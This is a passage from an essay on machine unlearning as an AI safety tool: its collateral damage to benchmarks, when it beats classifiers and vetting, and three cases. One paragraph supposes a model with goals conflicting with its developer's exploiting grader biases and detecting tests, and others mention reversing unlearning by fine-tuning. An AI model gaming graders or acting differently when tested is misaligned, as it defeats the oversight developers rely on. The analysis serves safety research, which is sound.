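Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning is much better suited to removing data than to controlling abilities. They think it is relatively straightforward to remove the effect of particular training examples. General knowledge that many examples support is harder to remove, and knowledge that is dangerous in some hands but useful in others is harder still. The hardest to remove are abilities that emerge when a model combines several harmless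 skills. For example, a model that has unlearned a way to break into computers might rebuild it from basic programming. They recommend looking for cases where unlearning can remove data effectively, and developing other ways to control abilities.

This is a good account of how hard it is to specify what a model should unlearn, but it is too optimistic about carrying out even the simplest requests. Removing the effect of one phone number still means retraining or using a method with no guarantee.

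Bogen and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that an answer may be innocuous in isolation but dangerous depending on what the person already knows and plans to do. For example, someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule might ask a model to explain a step, or ask about a single chemical reaction that is the only piece they lack. No change to the model can determine whether the answer is dangerous in such cases. They argue that the only sure way to prevent harmful uses would be to give up the flexibility that makes the model useful.

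The objection shows that unlearning alone can't make a model safe, but it applies equally to refusals and classifiers that are based only on the content of a request. Among the safeguards in the table, only vetting depends directly on who is asking. *The WMDP Benchmark* also presents unlearning as only one part of a larger effort, which could include screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening might stop a would-be attacker who has already obtained the instructions.

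### What else the model loses

Unlearning usually affects more than its target. When Li and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from the model Zephyr, its overall score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but also lost introductory virology and computer security.

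An average can easily hide losses like these. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If a model lost 30 points in two of them and nothing in the others, an equally weighted average would fall by only

2 × 30 ÷ 57 ≈ 1.1 points

A student who wanted help with an introductory virology course would notice a much bigger difference.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem partly to their retain set, which came from Wikipedia and gave the method little guidance on which virology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but their method worked better when the retained text was quite different from the forgotten text, because similar text could teach the model what it had just unlearned. So the text that would best protect related knowledge may also restore the knowledge being removed. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would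 outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

Damage can also accumulate. Barez and colleagues point out that when requests arrive one after another, each round of unlearning starts with a model that earlier rounds have already made worse. If each request cost a model half a percent of its remaining performance, 50 requests would leave it with

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78 percent

of what it had at first. Handling requests in batches might reduce the loss, but people would have to wait longer.

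Unlearning could also weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid them. They report no experiment on this, and Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions without having learned medicine. But noticing that a question is unfamiliar is easier than spotting a subtle flaw in a program, so a coding assistant that has unlearned how attacks work could plausibly write less secure code.

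Unlearning can draw attention to what a developer wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that unusual refusals can be used to work out what a model has unlearned.

### When unlearning is the better choice

The case for unlearning is strongest when several conditions hold together:

- The weights will be public, or somebody may steal them. Classifiers and vetting then offer no protection, and fine-tuning can remove refusals.
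- The developer can say where the target ends. Otherwise the model will lose too much, or keep enough to work out the rest.
- Few legitimate users need the knowledge, because unlearning takes it away from all of them.
- The knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. Otherwise a user can put it in the prompt, or the model can search for it.
- Retraining without the material would cost too much. If the developer can afford to retrain, filtering the data is likely to last longer.

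The unlearning method also has to survive the attacks that the model will face. Developers need unlearning most for open-weight models, because the alternatives fail there, but those are also the models where attackers can do the most to reverse it. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that its method doesn't stop people from retraining an open model on the dangerous material. Unlearning has less to withstand in a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, but the developer of a hosted model can also use classifiers and vetting, which are easier to correct.

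Safeguards aimed at users do less about risks that come from the model itself. Barez and colleagues note that models know something about how developers train and test them. A model whose goals conflicted with its developer's could use that knowledge, for instance by exploiting the known biases of the people who grade its answers. Vetting users would not help, and a classifier might miss the problem if each answer looked harmless. Unlearning could remove the knowledge, though a capable model might still infer from a test's content that it was being tested.

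### Three cases

The conditions lead to different conclusions for a laboratory protocol that would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, for skill in cyberattacks, and for one woman's home address.

| Condition | Pathogen protocol in an open-weight model | Cyber skills | One person's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights public or at risk of theft | Yes | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
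| Target has clear limits | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Few legitimate users need it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard to find elsewhere | Depends on the details | Often not | Varies |
| Retraining too costly | Often, once training is over | Usually | Yes, for one request |

The protocol is the best candidate for unlearning. It is fairly narrow, and the few scientists who need it can consult the original papers. There is also some evidence that unlearning can extend to dangerous facts the developer has not listed. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from their benchmark because they were too sensitive to publish. Their two models answered the withheld questions about as accurately as the published ones before unlearning, and scored similarly low on both sets afterwards.

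A developer who has not yet released the weights should still consider retraining on filtered data first, because nobody can recall the weights after release. If retraining is too expensive, the developer can try unlearning, then have experts attack the result by fine-tuning it and compare it with a similar model that never learned the protocol. If the experts can recover the protocol with little effort, the safest choice is to keep the weights private. Even if they can't, the model may still be able to use a protocol pasted into a prompt, so unlearning protects best against people who would struggle to find one.

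Cyber skills are a poor candidate for unlearning because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 already published software flaws, and it found 89.6 percent of them, according to Pogorelec. Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off. A model might have read about some of these flaws in training, so experience with new ones is more informative. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding the browser's flaws. Unlearning this skill would keep criminals from using the model to find flaws to exploit, but it would also keep Mozilla from using it to find and fix them.

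A hosted model with classifiers and vetting suits this case better, though it can leave out some defenders. Anthropic invites organisations to apply for Mythos, so a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no obvious way to get it. It can help to restrict what the model is used for as well as who uses it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos through a service that scans code for flaws, even if they have not gone through the cybersecurity vetting programme. This gives more defenders some of the benefit without giving them full access to the model.

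Developers of open-weight models don't have these options. If they remove enough knowledge to make attacks difficult, they may also damage the model's ordinary programming ability, and a model that keeps that ability may rediscover attacks by trial and error. Developers therefore mainly have to decide whether the benefits of releasing the weights justify the risk.

The woman's address meets more of the conditions, and Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because the data are specific and identifiable. But if the model is hosted, a filter is usually a better first step. The developer can install one quickly and test it on different ways of writing the address. The developer can also install it within the time California's privacy law gives businesses to answer a deletion request, which Bogen and colleagues report is 45 days, or 90 with an extension.

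If she objects to the company using her data, and not just to strangers finding her home, the developer should also leave her records out of the next model's training data.

The case for unlearning is stronger if the developer is about to release the model's weights, because it can't control the copies afterward. For a woman whose address the model has learned, even suppression could then protect her from casual searches. Shankar and colleagues set a higher standard for personal data. They say unlearning should weaken the model's internal representation of the data, because attackers may use a small amount of retraining to recover it. That standard makes sense if she has a determined stalker. For most people, Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether the result was perfect. Unlearning the address before release could be one such step,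 even if an expert could recover it.
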